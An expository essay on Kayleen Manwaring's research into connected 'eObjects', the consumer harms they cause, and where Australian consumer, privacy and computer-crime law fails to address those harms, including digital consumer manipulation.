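# Kayleen Manwaring on Emerging Information Technologies and the Challenges They Pose for Consumers

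## The concepts behind the 2017 article: connected objects and gaps in the law

"Emerging Information Technologies: Challenges for Consumers" is a 2017 article by the Australian law scholar Kayleen Manwaring in the *Oxford University Commonwealth Law Journal*. It is about what can go wrong for consumers when everyday objects collect data, communicate and act. People commonly call these objects and the systems around them the "Internet of Things". The term has no agreed definition, but most people use it to mean things like networked refrigerators, cars, door locks and fitness trackers.

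Before she took up the subject, Manwaring spent many years as a commercial lawyer in Sydney and London, working mainly on technology contracts, intellectual property and communications, according to UNSW, the Sydney university where she is now an associate professor. The article belongs to the same project as her doctoral thesis. In the thesis abstract, she describes her method as breaking the technology down into its attributes, finding where those attributes could lead to results that conflict with the goals of Australian consumer protection law, and then asking whether the law can deal with those conflicts.

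That method needs a definition of the technology and an account of how law falls behind it. Manwaring developed the definition in 2015 with Roger Clarke, a consultant and academic in information systems. She set out the legal account in *Kickstarting Reconnection*, a companion article also from 2017, drawing on earlier theorists of law and technology.

### What counts as a connected object

By 2015 the field had too many overlapping names. Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at the Xerox PARC laboratory, had coined "ubiquitous computing" in the early 1990s to describe tiny communicating devices spread through ordinary surroundings. IBM promoted a very similar research programme as "pervasive computing". "Ambient intelligence" came out of workshops that the electronics company Philips commissioned in 1998, and it caught on in Europe largely because the European Union funded research under that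 name. Also in 1998, Kevin Ashton pitched an "Internet of Things" to the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, proposing to add radio tags and other sensors to everyday products.

Manwaring and Clarke (2015), in *Surfing the third wave of computing*, reviewed how writers had used these terms and found that usage varied by country, researcher, date and often research funder. In 2002, for instance, two researchers distinguished ubiquitous from pervasive computing by how mobile the devices were, but by the middle of the decade most authors treated the words as synonyms. "Internet of Things" is too narrow if taken literally, since a door lock controlled from a phone may communicate over Bluetooth without using internet protocols. Much of the literature on "ambient intelligence" used "intelligent" to mean little more than making people's lives easier. Manwaring and Clarke complained that legal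 scholars were assuming a consistency in the technical literature that did not exist. This inconsistency makes it hard to say whether a rule covers a given device.

Their replacement was the "eObject", short for "enhanced object". An eObject is a thing that is not inherently computerised and has six core attributes: it is a physical object, it contains at least one computer processor, the processor is physically embedded in it, and it can collect data, process data and communicate. Anything that lacks one of the six is not an eObject. The definition excludes desktop computers but includes an animal or a person with a communicating implant. Many eObjects can also move or change things in the physical world, but this is not a core attribute. Smartphones fit the definition least well; Manwaring and Clarke include them even though a modern phone is hard to describe as anything other than a computer.

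Beyond the core, they list seventeen attributes that many eObjects have, though few to the same degree. The list can be used as a checklist. Someone worried about the protection of location data, for example, would look for objects that are identifiable, easy to locate and vulnerable to attack.

### An insulin pump, attribute by attribute

Eight of the common attributes affect consumers most directly, and an insulin pump can illustrate all of them. A person with diabetes might wear a pump that reads a glucose sensor under the skin, adjusts the insulin dose and sends data to a phone app.

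The pump has active capacity, meaning that it can affect the physical world. It delivers insulin into the body, so a fault can cause an overdose. It has autonomy to the extent that it sets the dose without the wearer's input. A pump that doses only when its wearer presses a button has much less. The risks of autonomy that Manwaring lists include loss of user control, behaviour that nobody anticipated, and algorithms that users cannot inspect, so that errors in them go undiscovered. Adaptability, which engineers usually call context-awareness, is the pump's capacity to respond to its wearer's current condition, which requires a constant supply of intimate data.

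Dependency is reliance on remote services or infrastructure. If the pump's alerts run through the manufacturer's servers, the device works fully only while another party keeps those servers running. Mobility means that the pump operates while its wearer is on the move (an object that can be carried but not used in transit is merely portable). A mobile device is also likely to suffer from volatility, meaning that its battery runs down, its wireless connection drops, and its memory and processing power are limited. These problems are a nuisance in a fitness tracker, but Manwaring singles out wirelessly controlled insulin pumps and pacemakers because their failure can cause serious physical injury.

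Vulnerability covers theft and damage as well as security breaches. The press reported as early as 2011 that insulin pumps were open to remote attack. Manwaring cites the usual explanations for weak security in connected goods: their makers have little experience with security, small devices may lack the processing power for strong encryption, and most cannot accept software updates. Even a large manufacturer can be slow to respond. General Motors took nearly five years to fully protect its cars against an attack that researchers had identified in 2010.

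The 2015 list does not use the term "visibility", but the concept belongs to the attribute of human-computer interaction, which ranges from explicit actions, such as tapping a phone, to interactions that people barely notice. Manwaring points out that the wearer of an insulin pump thinks of herself as injecting insulin, and not as supplying information to a company in the way she would when filling in a form on a website.

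The attributes matter most in combination. An intruder who breaks into a pump with active capacity can alter a dose, whereas a break-in at a medical database lets them read or alter records. The pump, sensor, app and servers may also come from different companies, so a consumer with a faulty pump may not know which one to blame. Manwaring uses the term "provider network" for everyone who helps supply an eObject's hardware, software, services and data handling.

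Her unit of analysis is the connected object. She covers data analytics and artificial intelligence through the data such objects collect, what firms infer from it and the decisions the objects then make. One of her examples is the beacon, a small sensor that shops were installing around 2015. It detects a customer's phone in, say, the shoe aisle and prompts an app to offer a discount, which can be based on the customer's purchase history. Manwaring and Clarke avoided calling such objects "intelligent" because the word's meaning is so contested, and treated decision-making as part of autonomy. Because the definition starts from objects, it excludes a website that profiles its visitors on a desktop computer, even if the website exploits them in the same way.

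The category may also be too wide. It includes both a hairbrush with a sensor and a driverless car, and it is hard to say much that is true of both. Clarke later argued for dividing the field into segments before generalising about harms and safeguards. He still thought the 2015 attributes were relevant to drawing the divisions, but wanted closer attention to how each kind of object is associated with the individual consumer. The term "eObjects" also did not displace "IoT", which Manwaring and Cachelin Hall used when they wrote for the Australian Council of Learned Academies in 2019.

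### When the law no longer fits

The legal half of the framework starts from the idea of "regulatory disconnection", which comes from the British legal scholar Roger Brownsword. It is a gap between existing rules, made for earlier conditions, and what people can now do with new technology. Closing the gap is called "reconnection", the term used in the companion article's title.

The gap in the law arises from sociotechnical change, which includes new things, activities and relationships and does not require a new invention. Manwaring relies here on Bert-Jaap Koops, a scholar of technology regulation, who argued that a change in the scale of a technology often raises regulatory questions by itself. In 2017 it was still new for kettles and baby monitors to have internet connections, though the connections themselves were an old technology. The forecasts she cites for the number of connected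 devices in 2020 ranged from 25 billion to 50 billion.

Manwaring's standard for identifying a gap in the law varies a little between works. In *Legal, social and human rights challenges*, she and Hall describe rules that have become disconnected from societal expectations. In her thesis, the test is whether outcomes conflict with the goals of Australian consumer protection law. The second test seems more usable, because a reader can look for those goals in statutes and cases but would have to guess what society expects of a smart refrigerator.

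New technology does not always create a gap in the law. If someone steals a driverless car, the theft is an offence under section 154F of the New South Wales Crimes Act 1900, regardless of the car's computers. But if the thief then has an accident in the car and injures someone, Manwaring sees considerable uncertainty about whether liability would fall on the thief, the owner, the manufacturer or the outside developers whose faulty software allowed the theft. It is therefore more useful to ask how particular rules apply to particular conduct than to ask whether the law is out of date.

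Manwaring sorts the difficulties into four kinds of legal problem and gives examples of each. The classification comes from Lyria Bennett Moses, another law scholar at UNSW, who proposed it in 2007.

| Kind of problem | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New harms or benefits | New conduct needs a special rule to ban, restrict, encourage or coordinate it, and there is none | Carmakers can settle in advance whom a driverless car should hit if it cannot avoid a crash, a choice that human drivers make in a split second |
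| Uncertainty | People cannot tell how an existing rule applies, perhaps because the new conduct fits no category or fits two that conflict | Who pays after the stolen car crashes |
| Over- or under-inclusiveness | A rule catches conduct that it should leave alone, or misses conduct that it should catch | Western Australia's computer intrusion offence protects only systems with passwords, which a cheap connected device may lack |
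| Obsolescence | The conduct has died out, the facts behind the rule have changed, or enforcement has become prohibitively difficult | New York required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, which makes less sense once a car can steer itself |

These problems can overlap, as in a case she discusses at length. Australian copyright law lets people record television programmes to watch later in private. Optus, a telecommunications company, recorded free-to-air football for customers to view on their phones or computers. It kept each customer's copy on its own servers, at least partly because phones of the time could not store such large files. For the customer, this was the same as recording a match at home, and the trial judge took that approach. In 2012 the Full Federal Court disagreed and found a breach of copyright. A technical limit of mobile devices had therefore helped change the legal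 result, because it affected where the copies were stored. Courts in the United States and Singapore had reasoned more like the trial judge, and a Japanese court more like the Full Court.

The ruling settled the point for that service, though the judges accepted that other technical arrangements might lead to a different result. It also left a possible problem of under-inclusiveness, since private users had lost a protection they arguably should have. Whether they should have it depends on how one weighs their interests against those of the football codes and Telstra, the rival that had bought exclusive mobile rights. Bennett Moses's categories can be used to classify the problem but not to decide who should win, and Manwaring accepts that such questions call for a policy decision.

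A year earlier, in *Surfing the Third Wave of Computing*, a paper on her doctoral plans, Manwaring had suggested a fifth category, "practical uncertainty", for cases in which judges would probably reach the right answer eventually but the delay does damage, for instance through a surge of lawsuits or higher insurance premiums. The 2017 companion article raises the same concern without using the term. If a maker of connected medical devices cannot tell whether its insurance will cover a claim, it may invest less in developing them, whatever a court later decides.

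### Why analyse the problem early

Courts and parliaments do eventually adapt the law to new technology. New South Wales created a right to sue for wrongful death in 1846, after the arrival of the railways, and in 2006 a Federal Court judge held that a click on a website button could amount to a signed contract in writing. Manwaring argues against simply waiting because of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980 as the "dilemma of social control". Early in the life of a technology, nobody knows enough about its harms to regulate it well. By the time the harms are clear, firms have invested in a particular design, changing it is expensive, and those who profit from it will resist. Manwaring concludes that in some cases it may make sense to legislate before the technology is fully developed or its risks fully known. She considered the dilemma "real and immediate"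 because so many eObjects were already on sale or in advanced prototype.

She is almost as worried about legislating too soon or too much. Quoting Michael Kirby, a former judge of the High Court of Australia, she warns that this may be "an option worse than doing nothing", especially where it burdens investment in useful technology or drives it offshore. Her warnings against acting too late and too soon are in tension, and she offers no formula for when to act. She recommends identifying early the specific harm or benefit, and the kind of legal problem it raises, before anyone drafts a rule. A legislature that follows this advice could still act at the wrong time, but it would at least know what problem it was trying to fix.

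## What can go wrong for consumers

The first step in that advice is to identify the harm. When Manwaring wrote *Kickstarting Reconnection*, most of the literature on connected objects dealt with privacy and security. Her own list of harms is longer and includes lenders switching off cars and manufacturers stopping farmers from repairing their own tractors.

The five groups of harm described below come from the 2019 paper by Manwaring and Hall: imperfection, provider control and lack of support, value taken after supply, complexity, and reduced choice. That paper draws on the same doctoral research as the 2017 article and cites the article on several points, including the provider network, unobtrusive data collection and the limits that intellectual property law places on users.

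Manwaring expects the technology to help people with disabilities live more independently, improve healthcare and aged care, and make transport and farming more efficient. BusinessThink's *Sitting target*, an interview with her from about 2018, adds everyday examples, such as a refrigerator that orders food when supplies run low. She worries that distrust will keep people from these benefits. Since she began studying the subject in 2012, she has repeatedly seen consumers treat these devices as a "Hobson's choice", in which they either accept a device with all its problems or go without.

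### Devices that fail or let strangers in

The first group, imperfection, covers devices that are insecure, unreliable or inaccurate. Besides the makers' inexperience, Manwaring and Hall blame thin profit margins, which leave companies little incentive to make their devices dependable. They expect cars to be among the devices that do the most physical harm if hacked. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after security researchers demonstrated a flaw that let them control the brakes, steering and transmission remotely.

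Other break-ins harmed consumers. In 2012 intruders got into SecurView cameras, which people used as baby monitors and for home security, and posted feeds from 700 of them online. The system had been sending login details unencrypted, and the US Federal Trade Commission later took action. In 2017 the commission also sued D-Link, a maker of cameras and routers, over weak security, although nobody had reported an incident.

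A hacked device may also harm people other than its owner. In October 2016 attackers used an estimated 100,000 hijacked devices, including cameras and video recorders, to flood the internet company Dyn with traffic, which took down Twitter, Netflix and many other sites. In another case, a university's own light bulbs, lamp posts and vending machines slowed its internet service. The owner of a hijacked camera may notice nothing wrong with it, and so has little reason to complain or to pay more for a safer one.

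Devices can also do harm without any intruder. A physical disturbance can mislead a sensor, an algorithm can be wrong, and a record can become corrupted. In a hypothetical example from Manwaring and Hall, a wrong glucose reading leads an insulin pump to give an overdose or no insulin at all. They also cite accidents from the mid-1980s, before connected objects, in which computerised radiotherapy machines gave hospital patients massive overdoses of radiation, partly because of an incorrect zero in a fail-safe counter. Two people died. Manwaring and Hall argue that such accidents could become more likely as autonomous devices spread, especially if the devices are also easy to hack. This is plausible, but they give no accident rates to support it.

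Bad data can also have legal consequences. Researchers have questioned the accuracy of fitness and sleep trackers, yet courts have heard evidence from wearable devices in criminal cases, including a murder case.

### What a provider can do after the sale

Someone in the provider network can often change what a connected appliance does, limit what it works with or turn it off after the customer takes it home, which the maker of a conventional appliance cannot do. This can happen without the owner's consent and sometimes without the owner knowing. The attribute of dependency, together with the device's ability to receive instructions, makes this possible.

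The most direct form is remote disablement. By late 2014, about two million cars in the United States had a starter interrupter, which lets a lender or its agent use a mobile phone to stop the car from starting. The loan contract allows this when the borrower falls behind on repayments. Manwaring and Hall object that it gives the lender a powerful means of private enforcement "without the protections offered to a defendant in court proceedings". A borrower who disputes the debt, or who needs the car in an emergency, has nobody to appeal to before the car stops working. One mother alleged that a disabled car prevented her from taking her asthmatic child to hospital, and another woman alleged that hers lost power while she was driving, forcing her off the road. Two allegations and a count of installations are not enough to establish how often lenders use or misuse the device.

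Consumers can also lose the use of a device when its provider stops supporting it. Nest, a Google-owned maker of home devices, bought Revolv, which made a hub for controlling household equipment, and then refused to support the hub. According to Manwaring (2017), in *Five things every consumer should know about the 'Internet of Things'*, Revolv's products stopped working less than two years after their release, although the customers had not missed a payment or broken a rule. A provider can also issue a software upgrade that slows old hardware until it is useless. The customer then has to buy a replacement, which adds to electronic waste.

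Manwaring had owned a Pebble smartwatch for two months and was about to return it under warranty when Pebble announced that it was selling its software to Fitbit and closing down. The closure made Pebble's warranties worthless in practice.

Providers can also remove content from a working device. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* from customers' e-book readers after discovering that an unlicensed vendor had put the book in its store. As with Revolv, the product may have been good when it was sold and become defective only because of something the provider did later. Lindsay, Wilkinson and Wright (2022), in *Regulating to Protect Security & Privacy in the Internet of Things (IoT)*, identified the same difficulty when they proposed that manufacturers be responsible for safety defects introduced by software updates.

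### Income from a device already sold

A company that sells a connected device, unlike one that sells an ordinary kettle, can keep earning from it after the sale through subscriptions, commissions on goods the device orders automatically, and the data it collects. The company can also make that data hard to transfer to a rival's product, which makes it harder for customers to switch brands. Manwaring and Hall call this "significant post-supply value". That value gives providers a reason to collect more data than the customer expects and to restrict what the customer does with the product.

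Several attributes of these devices make their data valuable. Mobile devices go where their owners go, and fixed ones record whoever comes near them. Many devices have a single owner, so their records describe that person closely. People may never think to object because the collection is unobtrusive. Even when a company asks for consent, people usually have to accept a long, vague policy or not use the product.

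The television maker Vizio agreed to pay US$2.2 million to US regulators, who alleged that it had tracked what people watched without proper consent. In a class action against the maker of the We-Vibe, a phone-controlled vibrator, the plaintiff alleged that the company's app secretly recorded when and how customers used the vibrator and linked the records to their email addresses. Both cases were settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. In February 2019, Google itself revealed that Nest's home security system contained a microphone. The product had been on sale since 2017, and its specifications had never mentioned one.

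The restrictions on use come mostly from software. The buyer owns the physical object but usually has only a licence for the program that makes it run. If the licence is not transferable, a second-hand buyer may get a device they have no right to operate. An owner who wants to repair the device may need to get past a digital lock, which is usually illegal even if the repair is harmless. An owner who does this faces penalties under copyright or anti-hacking law, as well as a claim for breach of contract.

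American farmers have fought John Deere over this for years. In 2015, despite the company's objections, the US Copyright Office granted a three-year exemption that let owners modify vehicle software. A year later the company issued a licence agreement that prohibited almost all such changes. Manwaring and Hall read this as an attempt to regain by contract what it had lost under copyright law, and to keep repairs for its own contractors. The dispute is good evidence of how the restriction works but weaker evidence about household consumers, since farmers are running businesses, which Manwaring and Hall count among the "customers" they discuss.

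### Too many firms and too many contracts

Even a thermostat may require separate contracts for its hardware, software, installation, app, payment service and internet connection. Some of the companies involved may not know the others exist. In 2016 the legal scholars Guido Noto La Diega and Ian Walden examined the Nest thermostat and found at least 13 documents setting out the parties' rights and responsibilities. The Nest is only one product, but it was a simple device by the standards of a connected home.

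Clarke explains that connected objects are worse in this respect than much other information technology because their suppliers tend to form networks whose members come and go, whereas computer suppliers often form chains that stay fairly stable for long periods. A security check on a device can be out of date as soon as one supplier is replaced, and the replacement may not do quite the same job.

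Problems for consumers start before purchase. To compare two products, a buyer would need to know what each does when its connection fails, which other brands it works with, what it will cost to run and what it does with data. Companies often show the price first and the other terms during set-up, after the customer has unpacked the product. Small devices often have no screen to display terms. Manwaring and Hall also mention contracts plainly written for older technology or another country. Amazon's Dash Button, which reordered household goods at a press, came with two conflicting sets of terms. One tried to limit the company's liability to zero and the other to US$50. Even legal training is not much help, as Manwaring told BusinessThink: "I don't understand half the privacy policies that are out there."

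Having several firms involved also makes it harder to establish who is at fault when something breaks. If a network failure corrupts some data and the device then fails to react to an important signal, the network operator can blame the device for handling the error badly, and the maker can blame the network. The consumer often has no technical records to settle the dispute. Australians are at a further disadvantage because they import most of their connected devices, and the contracts are likely to name a foreign court and foreign law. Few people will pay a lawyer to pursue a claim over a $200 device.

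### Less room to choose

Manwaring and Hall's last group of harms concerns consumers' freedom of choice. Unconnected versions of ordinary products may disappear. If makers earn enough from data and subscriptions, they may stop selling plain televisions or refrigerators, leaving people who object to being monitored with no alternative. Devices that depend on a good connection may also not work for people in rural areas. The disappearance of unconnected products was a forecast in 2019, and Manwaring and Hall give no example of a product that had already become unavailable.

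Data-based discrimination had developed further. Some US health insurers gave discounts to customers who shared data from their fitness trackers. Customers who walk a lot may welcome the offer, but Manwaring and Hall point out that it amounts to charging extra for privacy, and that people who cannot afford the full price are not really free to refuse. They think insurers might also deny or limit cover for drivers who refuse a monitoring device in their car.

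This kind of discrimination is hard to challenge because the consumer rarely learns the reason for a decision. The company may hide its reasoning, or may not know it because it bought the system from a supplier who keeps the method secret. Manwaring and Hall wrote in 2019 that when a machine learning system makes the inference, it arguably cannot give an explanation that people would understand. Someone who pays more for insurance may therefore have no way to tell whether the cause is a real risk, a sensor error or prejudice in the data used to train the system.

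The paper's example of prejudice in training data is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned in early 2017 after finding that it did not rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The tool did not involve consumers or connected objects, so the example shows how bias can get into such a system, but not that insurers or retailers were treating device owners the same way.

This group also includes digital consumer manipulation, the use of data and digital technology to exploit a person's biases or vulnerabilities for commercial gain. Manwaring made it the main case study of her thesis. In 2019 most known examples came from ordinary online shopping, but she thought connected objects could help the practice grow. Nobody knew how common it was. Manwaring told BusinessThink that there was little public information about what companies inferred from data or whom they targeted, and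 that companies had few obligations to disclose it.

Manwaring expects the loss of choice to do the most harm to people who are least able to refuse. Wealthier customers may be able to pay for services that give them more control over their data. Someone who relies on a connected device to communicate or manage an illness may accept overcharging or intrusive terms because they cannot realistically do without the device.

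### One car, several harms

A driver might buy a connected car on credit and one day find that it will not start. The lender has fitted a starter interrupter, the insurer charges less in return for driving data, and the manufacturer's licence forbids changes to the software.

The cause could be a software fault, an intruder or the lender. The driver may not be able to tell, and each possibility points to a different company. An independent mechanic might find out, but the licence and a digital lock prevent access to the necessary software. If the lender disabled the car by mistake, the driver still has to get to work while disputing it. The insurer, meanwhile, may have months of data on how she drives, which she may have agreed to provide only because she could not afford the full premium. This one car has exposed her to all five groups of harm, and they make each other worse. For example,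 the repair restriction makes it harder to establish who is liable.

Clubbs Coldron and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing consumer law and policy in a society of cyborgs*, also emphasise combinations. They argue that novel problems arise when people depend on insecure products that can act physically, because companies then have more opportunities to trade unfairly and enforce unfair terms. Consumers International, the global federation of consumer groups, concluded more cautiously in its review *Testing our trust* (2017) that some of the problems were old ones made worse and others were quite new. Car repossession, for example, is an old practice, but lenders once had to collect the car and can now disable it by phone.

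The groups overlap so much that the harms could be divided in other ways. Clarke uses four headings: commercial interests, security, the physical self and personal data. He sorts mainly by what the consumer could lose, whereas Manwaring and Hall sort mainly by the source of the harm. Their approach is more useful to someone drafting a rule, who needs to know whose conduct to change. However, it is not fully consistent, because reduced choice is a result that problems in several of the other groups can cause, as when a company locks customers into its brand.

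Reports from Australia and overseas describe people using connected thermostats, locks and lights to harass or control their partners. This serious harm fits poorly into the five groups because the device may be working as designed, under a clear contract, with no interference from its provider. The person doing the harm is another member of the household who has the password. Manwaring and Hall discuss this harm separately, as a risk to women.

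## Where existing consumer law does not fit the harms

When Manwaring and Hall surveyed the field in 2019, Australia had no laws written specifically for connected objects. Many general laws applied to them, including the Australian Consumer Law (ACL), the national consumer statute. Whether these laws protect someone with a hacked lamp or a dead smart-home hub depends on the wording of particular rules.

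### Rules written for simpler products

Western Australia's hacking offence is the clearest misfit because it applies only where a password is in place. People who buy a connected device without a password usually can't add one, so an intruder who takes over the device may commit no offence under that section. The rule is under-inclusive, but the practical effect may be small because Commonwealth law also contains computer offences.

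Even a well-drafted hacking offence is hard to enforce, because hackers are hard to find and may be in another country. Under Bennett Moses's scheme, a rule is obsolete if it has become prohibitively difficult to enforce, but Manwaring does not call hacking laws obsolete. She would prefer carmakers, for instance, to take some responsibility for security flaws in their systems. In 2017 the detailed safety standards for cars generally did not cover the security of internet connections, and she expected manufacturers to exclude liability in their sale contracts.

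For household goods, the main protection is section 54 of the ACL, under which the seller and the manufacturer both guarantee that goods are of acceptable quality. Manwaring imagines a designer lamp with a security flaw. A hacker uses it to get into the owner's smart-home system, turns off the sprinklers and the fire alarm, and turns on the stove, and the house burns down. A lamp that does not light is clearly not of acceptable quality, but whether the guarantee also covers one that works but lets in a hacker would remain uncertain until a judge decided. Sellers cannot exclude the guarantee by contract. However, they can avoid liability for a defect by specifically disclosing it, so Manwaring predicts that they will add broad "disclosures" to their small print, with much the same effect as an exclusion clause.

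The owner of the burnt house might instead sue the manufacturer over a "safety defect", which goods have if they are less safe than "persons generally are entitled to expect". It is again uncertain how this test applies. Wright, Lindsay and Wilkinson, in *Who Is Responsible for an Internet of Unsafe Things*, point out that consumers know so little about the security of these products that it is unclear what the public can reasonably expect. A successful hack also does not always mean that the security was inadequate.

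A different difficulty arises when a provider disables a device after the sale, as with the Revolv hub. Section 54 concerns the quality of the goods supplied, and the hub worked when customers bought it. Customers could still argue that a hub that lasts less than two years is not durable, and durability is part of acceptable quality. An official draft, the *ACL Guide Consumer Guarantees Draft V 1.5* (2010), also lists a guarantee of "undisturbed possession", although the owner of a disabled hub still possesses it. Mondaq's *Statutory guarantees under the Competition and Consumer Act* describes an exception for failures that happen independently of human control after the goods leave the supplier. A company that deliberately switched off its product would struggle to rely on this exception.

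Manwaring and Hall do not work through these arguments. The guarantee problem looks like uncertainty, but it would become under-inclusiveness if courts considered only the day of sale. Stopping a borrower's car by phone is closer to a new harm, because the guarantees cover the car's quality and the borrower's complaint is that the lender did not have to go to court first.

It may also be unclear whom to sue. Under ordinary contract law, people can generally sue only the other party to their contract, but the ACL also lets buyers claim damages from a manufacturer that fails to meet certain guarantees, according to Mondaq. If the maker has no office in Australia, the importer counts as the manufacturer, which partly solves the problem for imported devices. These rules help less when the fault lies with an app developer or a cloud service, or when several members of the provider network contributed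 to it. Manwaring and Hall add that the company named in the contract may be a subsidiary with little money.

They also list the legal definition of "goods" as a problem, because older sale of goods legislation may not cover software. The ACL's definition expressly includes computer software, according to Australian Contract Law's *Consumer guarantees overview*, so the remaining doubt is about where goods end and services begin. The program inside a thermostat is goods, but the remote server that sends it instructions is probably a service, which comes with different guarantees, such as due care and skill. If the heating fails because the two did not work together, the owner may not know which guarantee applies.

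Privacy law has more serious gaps. The Privacy Act protects "personal information", and the journalist Ben Grubb tested the meaning of that phrase when he asked Telstra for the metadata it held on his use of its services. In 2017 the Full Federal Court favoured a narrow reading of the requirement that information be "about an individual". Manwaring and Hall concluded that the Act may not cover many types of consumer data. For example, a log of when a lamp was on could reveal a good deal about its user, but a company might argue that the log is about the lamp. The Act is also under-inclusive because it exempts most businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less.

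Where the Act does apply, consent overrides most of its safeguards, even when the customer had no real choice about giving it. This protection is even weaker for devices without screens. Manwaring cites a survey by the American legal scholar Scott Peppet of 20 popular devices, none of which had a privacy policy in the package or any indication of where to find one. For one product, a breathalyser that sent its readings to a phone, Peppet eventually found a policy in an obscure part of the company's website. The policy prohibited the deletion of user data. Australian organisations must take reasonable steps to make their policies available in an "appropriate" form, but it is uncertain what that means for a device with no screen. If a page on a website is enough, Manwaring thinks the rule may be under-inclusive too.

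Enforcement was also weak. Consumers could complain to the privacy regulator but could not sue directly under the Act. Civil penalties of up to A$2.1 million had been available since 2014, but no company had received one by 2019.

### From a hairbrush to a sale

Manwaring's fullest test of the ACL concerns digital consumer manipulation. Her article "Will emerging information technologies outpace consumer protection law?" appeared in the *Competition & Consumer Law Journal* in 2018, and a conference version, *Protecting consumers against manipulation in the context of emerging technologies*, sets out the argument in detail. The idea comes from the American legal scholar Ryan Calo (2014), who argued that firms no longer have to rely on a general understanding of human weakness because they can uncover, and even trigger, the frailties of individual consumers. He called this "digital market manipulation".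 Manwaring changed the name partly because "market manipulation" is already an offence in Australian financial law.

The conference paper illustrates the practice with a story about two neighbours, Jessica and Salil. Jessica looks in her bathroom mirror and complains aloud about her wrinkles. Her voice assistant, Max, picks this up, and her connected hairbrush warns that she is risking split ends. That evening she asks Max for videos on how to market her business, which has been slow. Anyone with access to this data could infer that she is worried about her looks and her work.

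The next day, at a shopping centre Max recommended, an electronic billboard shows a middle-aged woman who loses her job, uses a beauty product and becomes a glamorous chief executive. As Jessica heads for the exit, her phone offers her a wrinkle cream for $150 instead of $200, and she buys it. Later, while she is packing for a work trip, Max reminds her that her sister's birthday is tomorrow, and she asks it to order flowers. The price is about double what she paid two weeks earlier, but she has no time to think of another gift and her sister is having marital problems, so she confirms the order through the same device that collected the data.

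Salil has type 1 diabetes and wears a connected insulin pump. As he passes the doughnut shop, tired and about to go home, he gets a phone alert that his favourite doughnuts are on special. He gave in to a similar advertisement at about the same time last week.

The story is invented, but Manwaring included only practices possible with technology already on sale or at an advanced stage of development. In 2017, for instance, marketers could buy access to databases with the contact details of people who used insulin, had clinical depression or were addicted to gambling. A shop assistant meeting Jessica or Salil for the first time would not have this kind of information about them.

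### Misleading conduct and the "reasonable" consumer

Two sections of the ACL deal with misleading marketing. Section 29 bans a list of specific false or misleading representations, such as those about price or quality. Section 18 is broader and bans any conduct in trade or commerce that is misleading or deceptive, or likely to be. Nobody has to prove that a customer was deceived. In 2010 the High Court confirmed that section 18 can apply without a misrepresentation if the conduct leads someone into error or is likely to.

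The difficulty is what counts as an error. Manwaring's conference paper borrows a distinction that Craswell, another legal scholar, drew in 1985 between false beliefs about facts and the other ways in which advertising influences judgment. She calls the second kind "normative errors". Jessica, for example, has come to believe that she must hide her wrinkles to succeed in business, though she is not mistaken about the price of the wrinkle cream. The Australian judgments all concerned factual errors. Even in the cases about a seller's silence, the customer wrongly believed that the seller had disclosed everything important.

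The pricing of the flowers is probably lawful too, because sellers may charge different people different prices and Max said nothing false about the price. In 2016 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, issued guidance on pricing by algorithm, such as Uber's surge pricing. It did not object to the practice and warned companies only against making false claims about it.

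When there is a factual error, judges still consider how the conduct would affect "ordinary" or "reasonable" members of its target audience. The High Court held in 1982 that the law was not meant for people who fail to take reasonable care of their own interests, and in 2000 that courts could disregard reactions that are "extreme or fanciful". This is sensible for an advertisement that thousands of people see, since some of them will misunderstand almost anything. But Manwaring told BusinessThink that the point of some of the newer techniques "is to subvert 'reasonable' decision-making by consumers". A firm that waits until people are tired or short of time is trying to prevent them from taking the care that the test expects, and they will look less reasonable in court the better its technique works.

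The reasonable consumer test may be more flexible than this suggests. When a consumer sues for damages, judges consider what each side knew about the other, and Manwaring accepts that this can include what a marketer has learned from the consumer's devices. A court could then ask how a reasonable person in Salil's position would have understood the offer. He would probably still lose, because he knew what he was buying and what it cost. For people like him, having to show a factual error seems to be a bigger obstacle than the reasonable consumer test.

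### Unconscionable conduct

Section 21 of the ACL, which bans unconscionable conduct, does not require an error of any kind. A court may consider factors including bargaining power, undue pressure, unfair tactics and good faith. The section can apply to a "system of conduct" even if nobody has identified a victim, and Manwaring thinks an unsuccessful attempt to exploit consumers might be enough. A regulator would then not have to prove that a marketing technique works, which is often disputed.

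Manwaring's best precedent is a 2005 case in which a company, National Exchange, offered to buy people's shares at well below their market value. The company had printed an accurate estimate of that value on the back of the offer. The Full Federal Court held that the document was not misleading, but found the company's conduct unconscionable because it had set out to exploit inexperienced shareholders who were likely to act irrationally. This is close to the conduct Manwaring describes, except that the company used a mailing list rather than a data profile. She suggests that digital manipulation could be worse, since the firm may create the vulnerability as well as exploit it.

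*Kakavas v Crown Melbourne*, a 2013 High Court decision, is less encouraging. Kakavas was addicted to gambling, and the casino knew or should have known this. He lost because the judges thought he could still make rational decisions, such as excluding himself from the casino. The case concerned a narrower rule than section 21, and the court stressed that gambling was an unusual kind of transaction. Manwaring still takes it as a sign that judges tend to assume consumers are rational, even when their psychology makes that difficult.

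A business would find little guidance between these two cases. Judges have disagreed about whether the conduct must involve a high degree of "moral obloquy" or only fall short of community standards. Parliament has refused repeated calls for a definition or a list of examples, and the ACCC began its own guidance by conceding that the concept can be difficult to understand. The cases about unfair pressure generally involved face-to-face selling, and it was unclear whether judges would think a text message or a talking doll could be as persuasive. Manwaring concludes that section 21 probably prohibits many forms of digital manipulation, but that it is hard to predict which ones. She acknowledges that this uncertainty extends beyond digital manipulation, though she thinks it does more damage when technology is changing quickly.

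### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Persuading people to buy things is lawful and ordinary, so a rule against manipulation needs a limit. Manwaring and Hall compare two cases. A man passing the cosmetics aisle hears his favourite celebrity's voice offering a discount on face cream, and buys some. A habitual gambler passing a betting shop receives an offer of a higher credit limit. They suggest that people may think the gambler needs protection but the man buying face cream does not.

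Most people would probably agree, but the gambler's case differs in several ways. She has a compulsion, she could lose far more money, and the offer gives her the means to keep gambling. The comparison does not show which of these differences should matter in law. Jessica's wrinkle cream is as acceptable as the man's face cream if what matters is the size of the loss, but her case is closer to the gambler's if it is the deliberate use of a known weakness. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, a paper in *Internet Policy Review*, supports the second view, treating the threat to a person's autonomy as a deeper harm than any financial loss. A law based on this view would cover a lot of ordinary advertising, since advertisers have always appealed to people's worries about ageing.

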